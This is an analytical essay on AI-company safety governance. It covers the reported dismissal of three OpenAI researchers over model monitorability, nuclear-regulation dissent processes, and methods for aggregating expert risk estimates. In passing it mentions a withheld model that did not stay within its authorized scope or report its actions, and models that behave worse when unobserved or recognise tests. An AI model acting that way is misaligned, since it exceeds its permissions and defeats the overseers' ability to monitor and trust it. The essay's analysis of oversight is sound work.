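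Hindustan Times, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research at the time, then drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs, so Korbak talked to him too, through the company's internal chat and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

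On 1 September The Information, a news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", and the company began looking for the leaker. Its security staff questioned Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

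OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a 9 October statement printed by Financial Express, the company added that the investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

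The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. They also deny leaking to The Information, whose article, they say, damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Each describes a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces.
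- Balesni says the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations.
- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT staff to remove it. She opened one sensitive message by mistake and, according to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

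Outsiders can't establish what information the three shared, whether any of it was secret, what OpenAI's policies required during an investigation that the researchers call unprecedented, or what the company's motive was. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company might find a real breach and then punish it more harshly because the people involved had been troublesome. The best test would be how OpenAI treated other employees who had used Signal for similar work. If it only warned them, the researchers' suspicion would look much stronger. The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. Those are the right questions, even if the company has legal reasons not to answer them in public.

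The three dismissed employees probably couldn't rely on whistleblower law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says California protects employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who disclose information to private groups or the press. He withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were fair.

In their letter of 8 October, the researchers asked OpenAI's safety bodies to keep outside auditors, preserve monitorability, and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with these recommendations. If the leader meant it, the dispute was at least partly about who could pursue an agreed aim, and with whom. Balesni saw talks with outsiders as part of his job, because companies can't agree on a common limit without talking. A security investigator could see the same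 talks as a risk that closely guarded designs would leave the company. Once the case went to the investigators, they had to find out whether information had left by an approved route, but nobody had to decide whether the new designs were dangerous.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. His account is second-hand, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it by name. If it is true, the dismissals have narrowed the jurisdiction of everyone who does similar work, regardless of what the three dismissed employees did.

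### Who may know enough to judge

A person has to know a design to tell whether it makes a model harder to monitor. If a company shows the design only to the team building it, the only people who can judge it are those with the most reason to want it used. An alignment researcher who objects without having seen it will get details wrong, and her opponents can fairly point out the errors.

Secrecy limited the investigation of the Hugging Face attack in the same way. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Anthropic's later agreement with METR gives METR's staff access much like an employee's, but it excludes some information, such as model architectures, which Anthropic considers too likely to leak. METR's staff could therefore become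 expert on a great deal at Anthropic and still be unable to assess the danger that most worried Balesni. Similarly, if the chief executive in the launch meeting wants an independent second opinion on a secret design, there may be nobody independent who has permission to give one.

The companies have good reasons for secrecy. Rivals would copy a better design, and a leak might start the race towards unmonitorable models that the three researchers feared. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of planting an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Reuters' sources also complained that OpenAI kept much of its code in one shared repository, where employees could read technical details of projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems.

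Broad access to a company's designs makes theft easier, but it also lets safety researchers notice faults in other people's projects. Restricting access will probably reduce leaks, but it will also probably leave fewer people able to make an informed objection. To limit that loss, a company could give a few alignment researchers automatic access to every new design and write down which outsiders they may consult and through which channel. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four outside assessors may settle part of this.

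### When safety staff got their way

Safety staff have sometimes won without having any power to decide. According to the letter, Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. A petition using the word gathered 394 signatures from OpenAI employees, and in September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea. The term probably helped because it describes something managers already do. An executive can agree to pace development without admitting that his product is dangerous, whereas agreeing to stop might look like an admission.

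The clearest success is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The New York Times reported that the company withheld the model because of "security concerns raised by its researchers", so the people who found the problem apparently got the result they wanted. But OpenAI's head of safety systems had described a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope or tell users what it had done, which sounds more like an alignment failure. Whether the problem was classed as security or alignment mattered less than usual, because a security chief and an alignment researcher would both have wanted to hold back that model.

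Balesni's cause also advanced in December, when OpenAI's leaders proposed a monitorability threshold close to what he had circulated in August. His proposal may not have prompted theirs, since the company's chief scientist had publicly voiced the same worry. By December, Balesni, Korbak and Wang had been gone for two months, and other people at OpenAI would work out what the threshold should measure.

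## Formal dissent and technical authority in nuclear regulation and naval reactors

An employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the United States, can file a differing professional opinion (DPO) if they think the agency has made a technical mistake. A senior manager must then reply in writing with reasons. OpenAI's published rules didn't require anyone to answer the arguments of the three researchers it dismissed. The US Navy's reactor programme gives specialists more power than the NRC does, through an office whose approval everyone else needs.

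The DPO process dates from about 1976. A history compiled inside the NRC suggests that the agency created it because people were raising technical concerns in public.

### How a DPO works

Suppose an NRC engineer thinks the agency was wrong to approve a new cooling pump. Under its management directive on differing professional opinions (DPOs), NRC (2023) normally expects her to talk first to her supervisor or to the managers responsible for the approval. If that fails, she fills in a form describing the agency's position, why she disagrees, and what could happen if nobody acts. She can also name people she would like on the review panel. Nearly all employees and contractors may file, and they can raise legal and policy questions as well as technical ones. She can't file anonymously, but a manager can file on her behalf and try to keep her name from the others involved.

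The 2023 directive set a time goal for each step.

| Step | Who acts | Goal in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The programme manager, with the director of enforcement | 10 |
| Attempt at a quick settlement | The programme manager, the engineer and the person who would decide the case | 10 |
| Choosing a panel | The same people, with the director of enforcement | 10 |
| Review and report | The panel, normally three people | 75 |
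| Written decision | Usually the head of the office that issued the disputed document, or a deputy | 30 |

The panel's chair normally comes from a different office and can't be the engineer's supervisor or her supervisor's boss. One member normally comes from her list. People who helped form the disputed position should stay off the panel where possible. Before the review begins, the panel and the engineer agree on a written summary of her concerns, which makes the panel less likely to rebut a claim she never made.

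Under the directive, the panel must also ignore her qualifications and possible motives. Goldman advised novices to consider both, but the panel members aren't supposed to be novices and can examine the pump themselves.

The office head may reject the panel's conclusions, but must explain the decision in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. If the engineer is an employee, she can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if her case arose in an office that reports to them. The agency aims to complete an appeal within 77 business days, and the result is final. She must then carry out any work that follows from the decision, even if she still disagrees.

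The agency posts the outcome of every closed case on an internal website and keeps the file for 30 years. The engineer can ask for public release, but the manager who decided her case makes the final decision on which parts to release.

The steps add up to 135 business days, or about six months, and an appeal brings the total to about ten. The directive doesn't suspend the disputed decision in the meantime, although senior officials can act early if the danger looks immediate. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at Palo Verde in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with one generator, and the NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62. Staff filed DPOs against the extensions. A six-month review would finish after the 62 days had passed, so at best it could improve the next such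 decision.

### Objecting to a draft

Employees file a DPO to challenge a position the agency has already adopted, and use the non-concurrence process to object to a document while it is still a draft. According to auditors from the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, the non-concurrence process is open to people who had a role in creating or reviewing the document. If the agency issues the document anyway, the employee can still file a DPO about the same concerns.

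Staff papers for the commissioners are supposed to include any significant differing opinion, and if a DPO is associated with a document going to them, the case file must go too. In one paper proposing changes to reactor inspections, for example, NRC staff told the commissioners that a colleague who had worked on the recommendation had filed a non-concurrence about how to screen findings, and that they had considered it.

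### The earthquake dispute at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck worked at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast, as the NRC's senior resident inspector. In 2008 scientists identified the Shoreline fault less than a kilometre from the plant. In 2011 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, estimated how hard this fault and two others nearby could shake the site. The estimates ranged from 0.60 to 0.70 *g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.

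In the plant's licensing documents, the company had analysed an earthquake of 0.4 *g* with cautious assumptions about how buildings and equipment respond. It had used more lenient assumptions for an earthquake of 0.75 *g* on the larger Hosgri fault, which came to light during the plant's construction.

The new estimates were therefore acceptable by the Hosgri standard but too high by the 0.4 *g* standard. The company and the NRC used the Hosgri figure and concluded that the plant was safe. Peck argued that the licence required a comparison with the 0.4 *g* earthquake, using the stricter method. He thought the plant should shut down until the company had shown that its equipment would work by that standard, though he didn't claim to know that the equipment would fail.

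Peck first objected in 2012, through a non-concurrence on a draft inspection report, and filed his DPO in July 2013. The panel found no immediate or significant safety problem and accepted the Hosgri analysis as a proper basis for judging the new faults. The head of the reactor office rejected the DPO in May 2014. In August, the Associated Press published the substance of the dissent before the NRC released the file. Peck was by then teaching at the agency's training centre in Tennessee. The executive director rejected his appeal in September. The NRC allowed the plant to operate throughout.

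In 2019, after a new study of the plant's earthquake risk, NRC staff concluded that no further action was necessary. That supports the panel's view on safety, which no earthquake has tested, but it doesn't show that the agency had read the licence correctly in 2011.

Both sides used the same estimates of shaking but disagreed about which standard the plant had to meet, so knowing more about faults wouldn't have settled the dispute. Still, Peck could point to a number and a method, and the agency had to explain why they didn't apply. He lost, but he got an answer to the question he had asked, though it took fourteen months. His appeal went to a manager above the office whose position he had challenged.

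### Why so few people file

Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that staff use the two formal dissent processes about ten times a year or fewer (*NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026). The agency makes thousands of decisions a year. Filings may be rare because informal discussion resolves nearly all disagreements, or because staff are afraid to file. Counts of filings also don't measure how often a dissenter changed a decision.

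There is a good deal of evidence that NRC staff fear using the agency's processes for differing views. The *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2016), which 2,561 employees (70% of those invited) answered, found that these processes were among the three areas most in need of improvement. Staff worried that using them could have "potential negative consequences", and scores in this area were lower than in 2009 and 2012. In the next survey (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2020), which 2,132 employees answered, staff without supervisory duties, who are the most likely to need the processes, rated them significantly lower than the agency as a whole did. Senior and middle managers, who decide these cases, rated them higher by ten points or more.

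According to Utility Dive, everyone who answered an internal study's 2016 survey of DPO users felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement. So few people file that the group can't have been large, and those who felt badly treated may have been more inclined to reply. Feeling passed over also isn't proof of reprisal. But the study's author had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Lochbaum (2018) notes in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that she had managed both programmes for many years.

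Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC. The group's paper *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% of the workforce would be willing to raise a safety concern through a DPO, and 53% said their co-workers wouldn't use non-concurrence. The group doesn't give the wording of the questions, which could considerably change what the figures mean. The paper also quotes an employee in a focus group who described the unwritten policy as "you will not — not concur".

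The NRC prohibits reprisal against employees who file a formal dissent, forbids managers to lower their performance ratings for filing, and gives them working time to prepare their case. Much of the staff still feared reprisal. A manager can leave someone out of an interesting project without writing anything down, and few investigators could prove the reason.

### The faster process of 2026

In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its goal for processing a differing professional opinion (DPO) from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. The goal for a non-concurrence, which had historically taken 59 business days, fell to between 11 and 15. Reviewers now check first whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue, and they work on nothing else until they finish the case. A new screening tool ranks cases by their importance for safety, so that serious ones get more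 resources.

Part of the pressure came from outside. The ADVANCE Act, a federal law, directed the agency to keep any schedule effects of a differing opinion proportionate to its safety significance, and a presidential order required faster licensing. Former commissioners, managers and staff had also discussed improving the DPO process at a workshop in June 2025, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025). King told Nuclear News that many past cases had not been very significant and that the changes wouldn't make reviews less thorough.

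A quick answer helps a dissenter a great deal. One given within 21 business days would have come while the Palo Verde extension was still in effect. But the new process requires someone to estimate an objection's importance before anyone has examined it properly. In Peck's case, the agency thought the plant was safe and he thought nobody had shown that it was, so an early ranking of his objection could have decided much of the dispute. The NRC has also tried the new process on only a few cases. Its two pilots, both non-concurrences, took an average of 7.5 business days.

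A fair panel needs people who know the subject and didn't take part in the original decision, and such people are becoming scarcer. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that a commissioner told senators the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior specialists, and hired 59. The White House also proposed a 24.2% cut to the budget of the inspector general, who investigates complaints of reprisal. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that President Trump fired a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 after Hanson had spoken out for the agency's independence. Engineers who saw this may reasonably doubt how much a directive would protect them.

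### An admiral with eight years

Admiral Hyman Rickover built the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, known as Naval Reactors, and ran it for about three decades. When he retired in early 1982, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve the arrangement he left, and Congress later wrote it into law. The director serves eight years, longer than most military postings and most political careers in the Pentagon. The director works for both the Navy and the Department of Energy and has direct access to the heads of both.

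The director of Naval Reactors is responsible for the reactors from research and design through construction, crew training, operation and repair to disposal. If his engineers choose a valve that corrodes, the same office must maintain it for decades and eventually scrap it. They can't pass the problem to another department at launch, whereas a research team at an AI company can.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss of the space shuttle, studied Naval Reactors in 2003 as a possible model for NASA. It described a programme that encouraged minority opinions and bad news. If nobody dissented, managers were themselves responsible for a thorough and critical examination. At the NRC, by contrast, the dissenter has to start the process and accept the risk.

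Naval Reactors approves reactors that it helped to design, so it lacks the independence of an outside inspector. But its director is independent of the admirals who want a submarine at sea by a certain date. If he becomes attached to a bad design, nobody in the fleet has both the expertise and the authority to correct him, which makes the search for minority opinions more important.

The Navy reports thousands of reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident, which is an excellent record. But the programme also has carefully selected staff, strict training and a fairly small family of similar reactors. Like the carrier researchers, the Columbia board chose a successful programme for its comparison, so we can't tell from it how much the eight-year term or the minority opinions contributed.

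### Keeping technical judgement away from the schedule

A technical authority is a specialist office, independent of schedule and budget, whose approval a programme needs on technical safety questions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended one for NASA. The office would set the technical standards, alone decide whether to waive them, and independently check that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's costs or dates.

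Suppose a shuttle part is slightly outside its specification. If the programme manager can grant the waiver himself, he has to weigh an uncertain danger against a delay he will have to explain. Even if he is honest, he may find the reassuring analysis more convincing. If only the technical authority can grant the waiver, the manager still controls the schedule and can replace the part, change the mission or wait, but he can't lower the standard to avoid a delay.

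The board also wanted this office to decide what counted as an anomaly. Foam had struck earlier shuttles, and the programme had come to treat it largely as a maintenance matter, a classification that made the problem look harmless. An AI company has the same difficulty when it could classify a model's misuse of a password as either a security bug or an alignment failure.

Like any expert with a veto, a technical authority may be too cautious, so the manager should be able to appeal to someone above them both.

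### What an AI company could copy

Peck's objection could be answered because he could cite a standard. Reactor engineers have design codes, material tests and decades of operating records, yet they still disagreed about which standard applied. An AI company has a comparable basis for judging some questions, such as whether a sandbox blocks outside connections or whether a model has passed a capability threshold. A technical authority could reasonably take charge of these questions now. There is no such standard for judging whether a model has hidden aims, so an authority would mostly be enforcing its own judgement, though it could at least set the tests and passing scores before seeing any results.

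Someone also needs the power to withhold approval. The NRC can refuse a plant permission to operate, and the Navy can't use a reactor that the director of Naval Reactors hasn't approved. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't hold up a launch. A company could change this by requiring a technical officer to sign off before its largest training runs and before it first uses a new model internally. It could do this without a new science of alignment, but its executives would have to give up some power, and they could take it back by rewriting the rule.

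Career protection is probably the hardest part to copy. The Navy protects its director with a long term, while members of OpenAI's advisory group depend on the chief executive for reappointment each year. Longer terms would help, although Hanson's dismissal shows that a fixed term only works if the person at the top respects it. A junior researcher has no term, and the NRC surveys suggest that a ban on retaliation won't reassure her much by itself. Part of her pay may be in shares she hasn't yet received, so a company could promise that anyone it dismisses within two years of a formal objection will keep those shares. She would still risk losing interesting work.

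The dissent also needs a reader who didn't make the original decision. The NRC only partly meets this need, because the panel comes largely from outside the dispute but the office head usually rules on it. An AI company could instead have a director rule, advised by researchers from another project, if any of them know the design despite secrecy rules.

The NRC also monitors whether workers at the companies it regulates are afraid to speak up, a protection that AI companies lack. NRC (2026) announced that it had sent a "chilling effect letter" to Holtec, a nuclear company, after an inspection found a chilled work environment. The agency may not be a model employer, but its staff can question Holtec's managers without depending on them for promotion.

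Seeking out minority opinions is the easiest practice for AI companies to copy, because it doesn't require a law, a settled science or a new office. Before every major launch, the chief executive can ask who disagrees and, if nobody does, assign someone to build the case against it.

### Which AI channels require an answer?

AI companies have channels for complaints. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, let staff anonymously report possible non-compliance with the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promised to protect those who reported from retaliation, to investigate their reports, and to record its response to any confirmed breach. Reports about the officer could go to the board. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

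OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible violation of the framework or a concern about how the company is carrying it out. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports of non-compliance and to take corrective action if it confirms them. It also runs a hotline that accepts anonymous reports.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people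 or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must accept anonymous reports from these employees, give the employee who reported monthly updates on the investigation and the actions taken, and show the reports and responses to officers and directors every quarter.

The training engineer who traces a model's strange reasoning to a faulty reward might not qualify for this protection, because safety may not be part of her job. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected legal violations, but a faulty reward may not be illegal.

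| Channel | What a person can raise | What must follow | Must anyone answer the technical argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC differing professional opinion | Disagreement with an established position | A review and a written decision | Yes, with reasons |
| Anthropic, May 2025 policy | Possible breaches of the policy | An investigation, and a record of any correction | No published duty |
| OpenAI, April 2025 framework | Possible breaches, or concerns about how the framework works | An investigation of possible breaches | No published duty |
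| California's act | A catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | Monthly updates to the person and quarterly reports to directors | No, only to report progress and actions |

The three AI channels are mainly for reporting wrongdoing or grave danger. The alignment researcher in the launch meeting thinks her colleagues have misread the evidence, not that anyone has broken a rule. If she used California's process, the model could still go to customers on the 14th, and the company could meet its duty to update her by telling her a month after her report that it had investigated and taken no action.

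Non-concurrence suits her better than any of these or a DPO, because the company hasn't yet made its decision. At OpenAI, for example, she could decline to agree with the Capabilities Report and attach a page explaining why the tests can't detect what she found. The chief executive would have to add his reasons for disagreeing before he approved the launch. The board's safety committee would receive both and could see whether he had answered her point about the tests. He could still release the model, and she might still fear for her job.

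## Combining conflicting risk assessments into one decision

Suppose a chief executive asks five reviewers how likely a new model is to cause severe harm within a year of launch, and they answer 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 30%. Few AI companies have set a numerical limit on risk, but this one has promised not to launch a model if the chance is above 5%. The company still can't tell whether the model is within the limit, because that depends on how it combines the answers.

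| Method | Combined risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.6% | Don't launch |
| Median | 2% | Launch |
| Geometric mean of odds | About 2.1% | Launch |

The last figure comes from converting each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root, and converting the result back into a probability.

The reviewer who said 30% accounts for almost four fifths of the average, because the other four average only 2%. If the company uses the average, her estimate alone is enough to stop the launch. If it uses the median, the middle answer, she could have said 6% or 90% without changing the result.

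### What each formula assumes

Averaging makes sense if the chief executive thinks one of the five reviewers has understood the model correctly but has no idea which. He then faces a one-in-five chance that the danger is 30%, a one-in-five chance that it is 5%, and so on, for an overall risk of 7.6%. Averaging also keeps a minority's warning in the result, which matters when the harm would be far worse than a delay. But a reviewer can easily manipulate the average. If the most worried reviewer really believed 10%, the average would be 3.6% and the launch would go ahead, but she could stop it by saying 20%.

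The median suits a panel in which a reviewer may have made a large error or may be exaggerating. With five reviewers, comparing the median with a limit is the same as taking a majority vote on whether the risk is within the limit. The minority's view therefore has no effect on the result. If three reviewers put the risk at 2%, the median is 2% even if the other two are certain of disaster.

The geometric mean of odds treats the five answers as noisy readings of the same evidence. Its main advantage is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after the answers are combined. Suppose a safeguard fails a test, and all five reviewers agree that this failure is four times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. Everyone's odds go up fourfold, and the combined figure becomes 7.9% in either order. With the average, the chief executive gets 18% if each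 reviewer updates first and 25% if he updates the average himself. The second figure is higher because updating the average also gives more weight to the reviewer who thought danger most likely.

But the geometric mean gives a lot of weight to anyone who is very confident the model is safe. If the least worried reviewer said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the combined figure would fall from 2.1% to about 0.9%, while the average would barely move. If he said zero, the result would be zero, whatever the others estimated.

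None of these formulas works when the reviewers have separate evidence. In the launch meeting, the chief executive started at even odds and heard two independent, equally reliable opinions, each of which would have justified 80% alone. Together they raised the chief executive's estimate to 94%, whereas any average of the two would have been 80%.

He should therefore find out why the answers differ before he combines them. The reviewer at 30% may be the only one who has read the records of the model's reasoning, in which case the others should read them and answer again. She may also count a large theft as severe harm while the others count only deaths. If differences remain after that, the company should combine the answers using a formula it chose before anybody gave a number. Otherwise whoever prepares the summary can calculate all three results and report the convenient one.

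### The earthquake expert who moved the mean

American earthquake specialists had the same trouble in the 1980s when they estimated how likely the ground under nuclear plants was to shake harder than any given level. Most of the plants were in the eastern half of the country, where large earthquakes are rare. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Electric Power Research Institute, which the utilities fund, did another. According to later NRC guidance, the mean results of the two studies differed significantly, and so did the estimates of individual experts within each study.

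One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts favoured a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models did. His model raised the mean hazard so much that the analysts also published results without it, but it affected the median far less. The regulator also found it hard to settle on a formula. Its guidance for new plants relied on the median in 1997 and switched to the mean in 2007.

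The regulator, the Department of Energy and the utilities' institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should use experts. The committee deliberated for four years, and *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) describes the result, now known as the SSHAC process. The committee concluded that studies often disagreed because of how people ran them rather than because of the science.

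Its main remedy was to separate jobs that experts usually do all at once. A proponent argues for a particular model. A resource expert supplies data and explains its defects. An evaluator judges how well the data support each model, including any he has championed himself. An integrator combines these judgements into one distribution of possible answers and takes responsibility for it. Peer reviewers follow the work as it happens and can object if someone ignores a respectable view.

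The integrator tries to represent the "center, the body, and the range" of views that the informed technical community would hold if everyone in it had studied the same data, rather than counting votes. If one capable expert out of five defends a model, that model belongs in the range, but it doesn't automatically get a fifth of the weight.

In the more elaborate studies, experts meet in workshops to discuss first the data and then the competing models. At a later meeting, they see which of their assumptions affect the result most. If the five reviewers did this, they might find that the 30% estimate depends almost entirely on one belief, that the model behaves worse when nothing indicates that it is being watched. The other reviewers could then say how plausible they find that belief, which is easier to discuss than the number alone.

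The integrator would still have to choose a weight. If he gives the 30% view a weight of 10% and splits the rest equally among the other four, the combined risk is 4.8% and the company can launch, but a weight of 11% raises the risk to 5.1%, which rules out a launch. The SSHAC process can't make this choice precise, but it shows who made it and why.

A National Academies panel thought the committee's most important message was that a study improves when its sponsors choose the experts carefully and someone skilful runs their discussions. This is probably the easiest part for an AI company to adopt. The committee's process has four levels of increasing complexity and cost. A company with a launch on the 14th couldn't run the highest level, in which several evaluators each build their own full distribution, but it could appoint one integrator with no stake in the launch to read everything,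 call the proponents and write up the range of views in a week.

Users of the process hope for stable results, so that a second team following the same procedure would reach a similar answer. This is useful, but two teams can agree and both be wrong, and large earthquakes are too rare to show quickly whether they are. The published experience with the process also comes partly from its designers. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) reviews how the process had worked in real studies, and two of the five people who wrote it had served on the original committee.

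An AI company would also have to decide who belongs to the informed community. The concerned specialists and sceptical forecasters who spent weeks comparing their views in 2024 gave estimates that differed by more than a factor of 100, so the centre of the range depends heavily on whom the integrator includes. If the model's design is secret, the informed community may be the few dozen people who built it. Under later NRC guidance, the integrator instead looks for the range of technically defensible interpretations, which shifts the focus from who holds a view to whether anyone can defend it.

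### Weighting experts by their results

The mathematician Roger Cooke wanted to replace the integrator's judgement of the experts with a test. In his method, experts first answer calibration questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values. The true answer should fall below the lowest value on 5% of the questions, below the middle value on half of them, and above the highest value on 5%.

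Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one answer fall below his lowest values, nine in each of the two middle bands, and one above his highest values. If a reviewer instead gets five in each, half of the answers fell outside ranges meant to contain 90% of them. The chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly is about 1 in 7,000, and that probability is the reviewer's calibration score.

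The method multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The product sets the expert's weight in a weighted average, and anyone below a cut-off gets no weight. Cooke and his collaborators tested the method by holding back some of the calibration questions, and found that it usually predicts those answers better than an equal-weight average.

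The weight given to each reviewer's estimate could make a large difference to the launch decision. If one reviewer puts the risk at 30% and the others average 2%, the combined risk is 2% when her estimate gets no weight and 16% when it gets half.

Calibration questions about AI catastrophe are hard to write because there is no set of past catastrophes to test predictions against. A company can instead ask questions that will be answered within weeks, such as how many unauthorized actions a model will attempt in its next 10,000 tasks, what share of planted faults a monitor will catch, or how much a test score will rise with better tools. But a reviewer who answers these well has shown skill at predicting current models under observation, while the 30% estimate may concern a model that behaves well only when observed. Weighting reviewers by their scores on the easier questions could therefore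 give too much influence to someone who knows little about the risk being assessed.

Cooke's method is much more promising for parts of the assessment. A company could score its reviewers on questions about how often safeguards fail under attack, then weight their answers about safeguards accordingly. It would need a fair number of questions, since a badly overconfident person can score well on five by luck. Even if the company never used the weights, it and its reviewers would learn whose ranges are too narrow.

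### When the majority contradicts itself

Asking for yes or no instead of a percentage seems to avoid these problems, but it creates another. Suppose the company will launch a model only if the tests have revealed its full capabilities, including any dangerous ones, and the safeguards will hold. Three reviewers assess both conditions.

| Reviewer | Did the tests reach full capability? | Do the safeguards hold? | Launch? |
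|---|---|---|---|
| Training researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose three reviewers agree that a launch should go ahead only if two conditions are met. One thinks both are met, while the other two each think only one is met, and they disagree about which. Each reviewer is consistent, but the group accepts each condition by two to one and rejects the launch by two to one. A chief executive can therefore get the decision he wants by choosing whether they vote on the conditions or on the launch, and can truthfully report that he followed the majority either way.

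When safety experts vote on several connected claims, the majority's answers can contradict each other even if each expert's answers are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that any voting procedure will sometimes produce such a contradiction if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, counts everyone equally and treats every proposition alike.

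The two ways of voting lead to errors at different rates. Suppose each reviewer judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both conditions are true, voting on the conditions leads to approval 80% of the time, and voting on the launch 70%. If the tests were fine but the safeguards don't hold, voting on the conditions leads to wrongful approval 9% of the time, and voting on the launch 7%. Voting on the launch is more cautious in both cases, so a company that worries more about a bad launch than a month's delay has a reason to prefer it.

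Deferring to expertise gives a different answer from either vote. The security engineer presumably knows most about the safeguards and thinks they fail. The evaluator knows most about the tests and thinks they fell short. If the company follows each on their own subject, it will conclude that neither condition is met, even though a majority accepted both. The training researcher and the evaluator outvoted the engineer on the safeguards, but they may have assumed the safeguards worked because nobody had told them otherwise.

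### How many objections should stop a launch?

A company could also let each reviewer object or not, and stop a model if the objections reach a set number. Suppose each of five reviewers objects to a safe model 10% of the time and fails to object to a dangerous one 30% of the time. The second and third columns of the table are calculated from these rates, assuming the reviewers err independently. For instance, if one objection is enough to stop a model, the chance that a safe model is approved by all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

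| Objections needed to block | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models missed | Dangerous models missed, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single veto) | 41% | 0.2% | 20% |
| 2 | 8% | 3% | 20% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.9% | 16% | 21% |
| 5 (unanimous) | Almost none | 83% | 59% |

Letting any one expert veto a launch blocks nearly every dangerous model, but also two in five safe ones. Requiring two objections would be a sensible compromise for many companies. If one model in ten is dangerous, that rule is best when launching a dangerous model is between about 5 and 104 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Requiring a majority is better below that range, and a single veto is better above it.

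In the last column, the reviewers' errors are no longer assumed to be independent. Suppose that none of the five reviewers can see the danger in a fifth of dangerous models, perhaps because they all rely on the same test report and the model recognized the test. Each reviewer misses the danger in 12.5% of the rest, and so still misses 30% overall. The single veto now misses 20% of dangerous models, about 80 times as many as before and almost as many as a majority does.

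This weakens the case for a veto. If the false objections are still independent, a veto still blocks 41% of safe models, but it now stops almost no more dangerous ones than requiring two objections would. The veto would be the better rule only if a dangerous launch were about 3,500 times as bad as an unnecessary block. A company that adds vetoes without varying what the reviewers read may delay many more launches with little gain in safety. Giving one reviewer a different kind of evidence, such as the model's internal activity instead of its test results, could improve safety more than adding five reviewers who read the same report.

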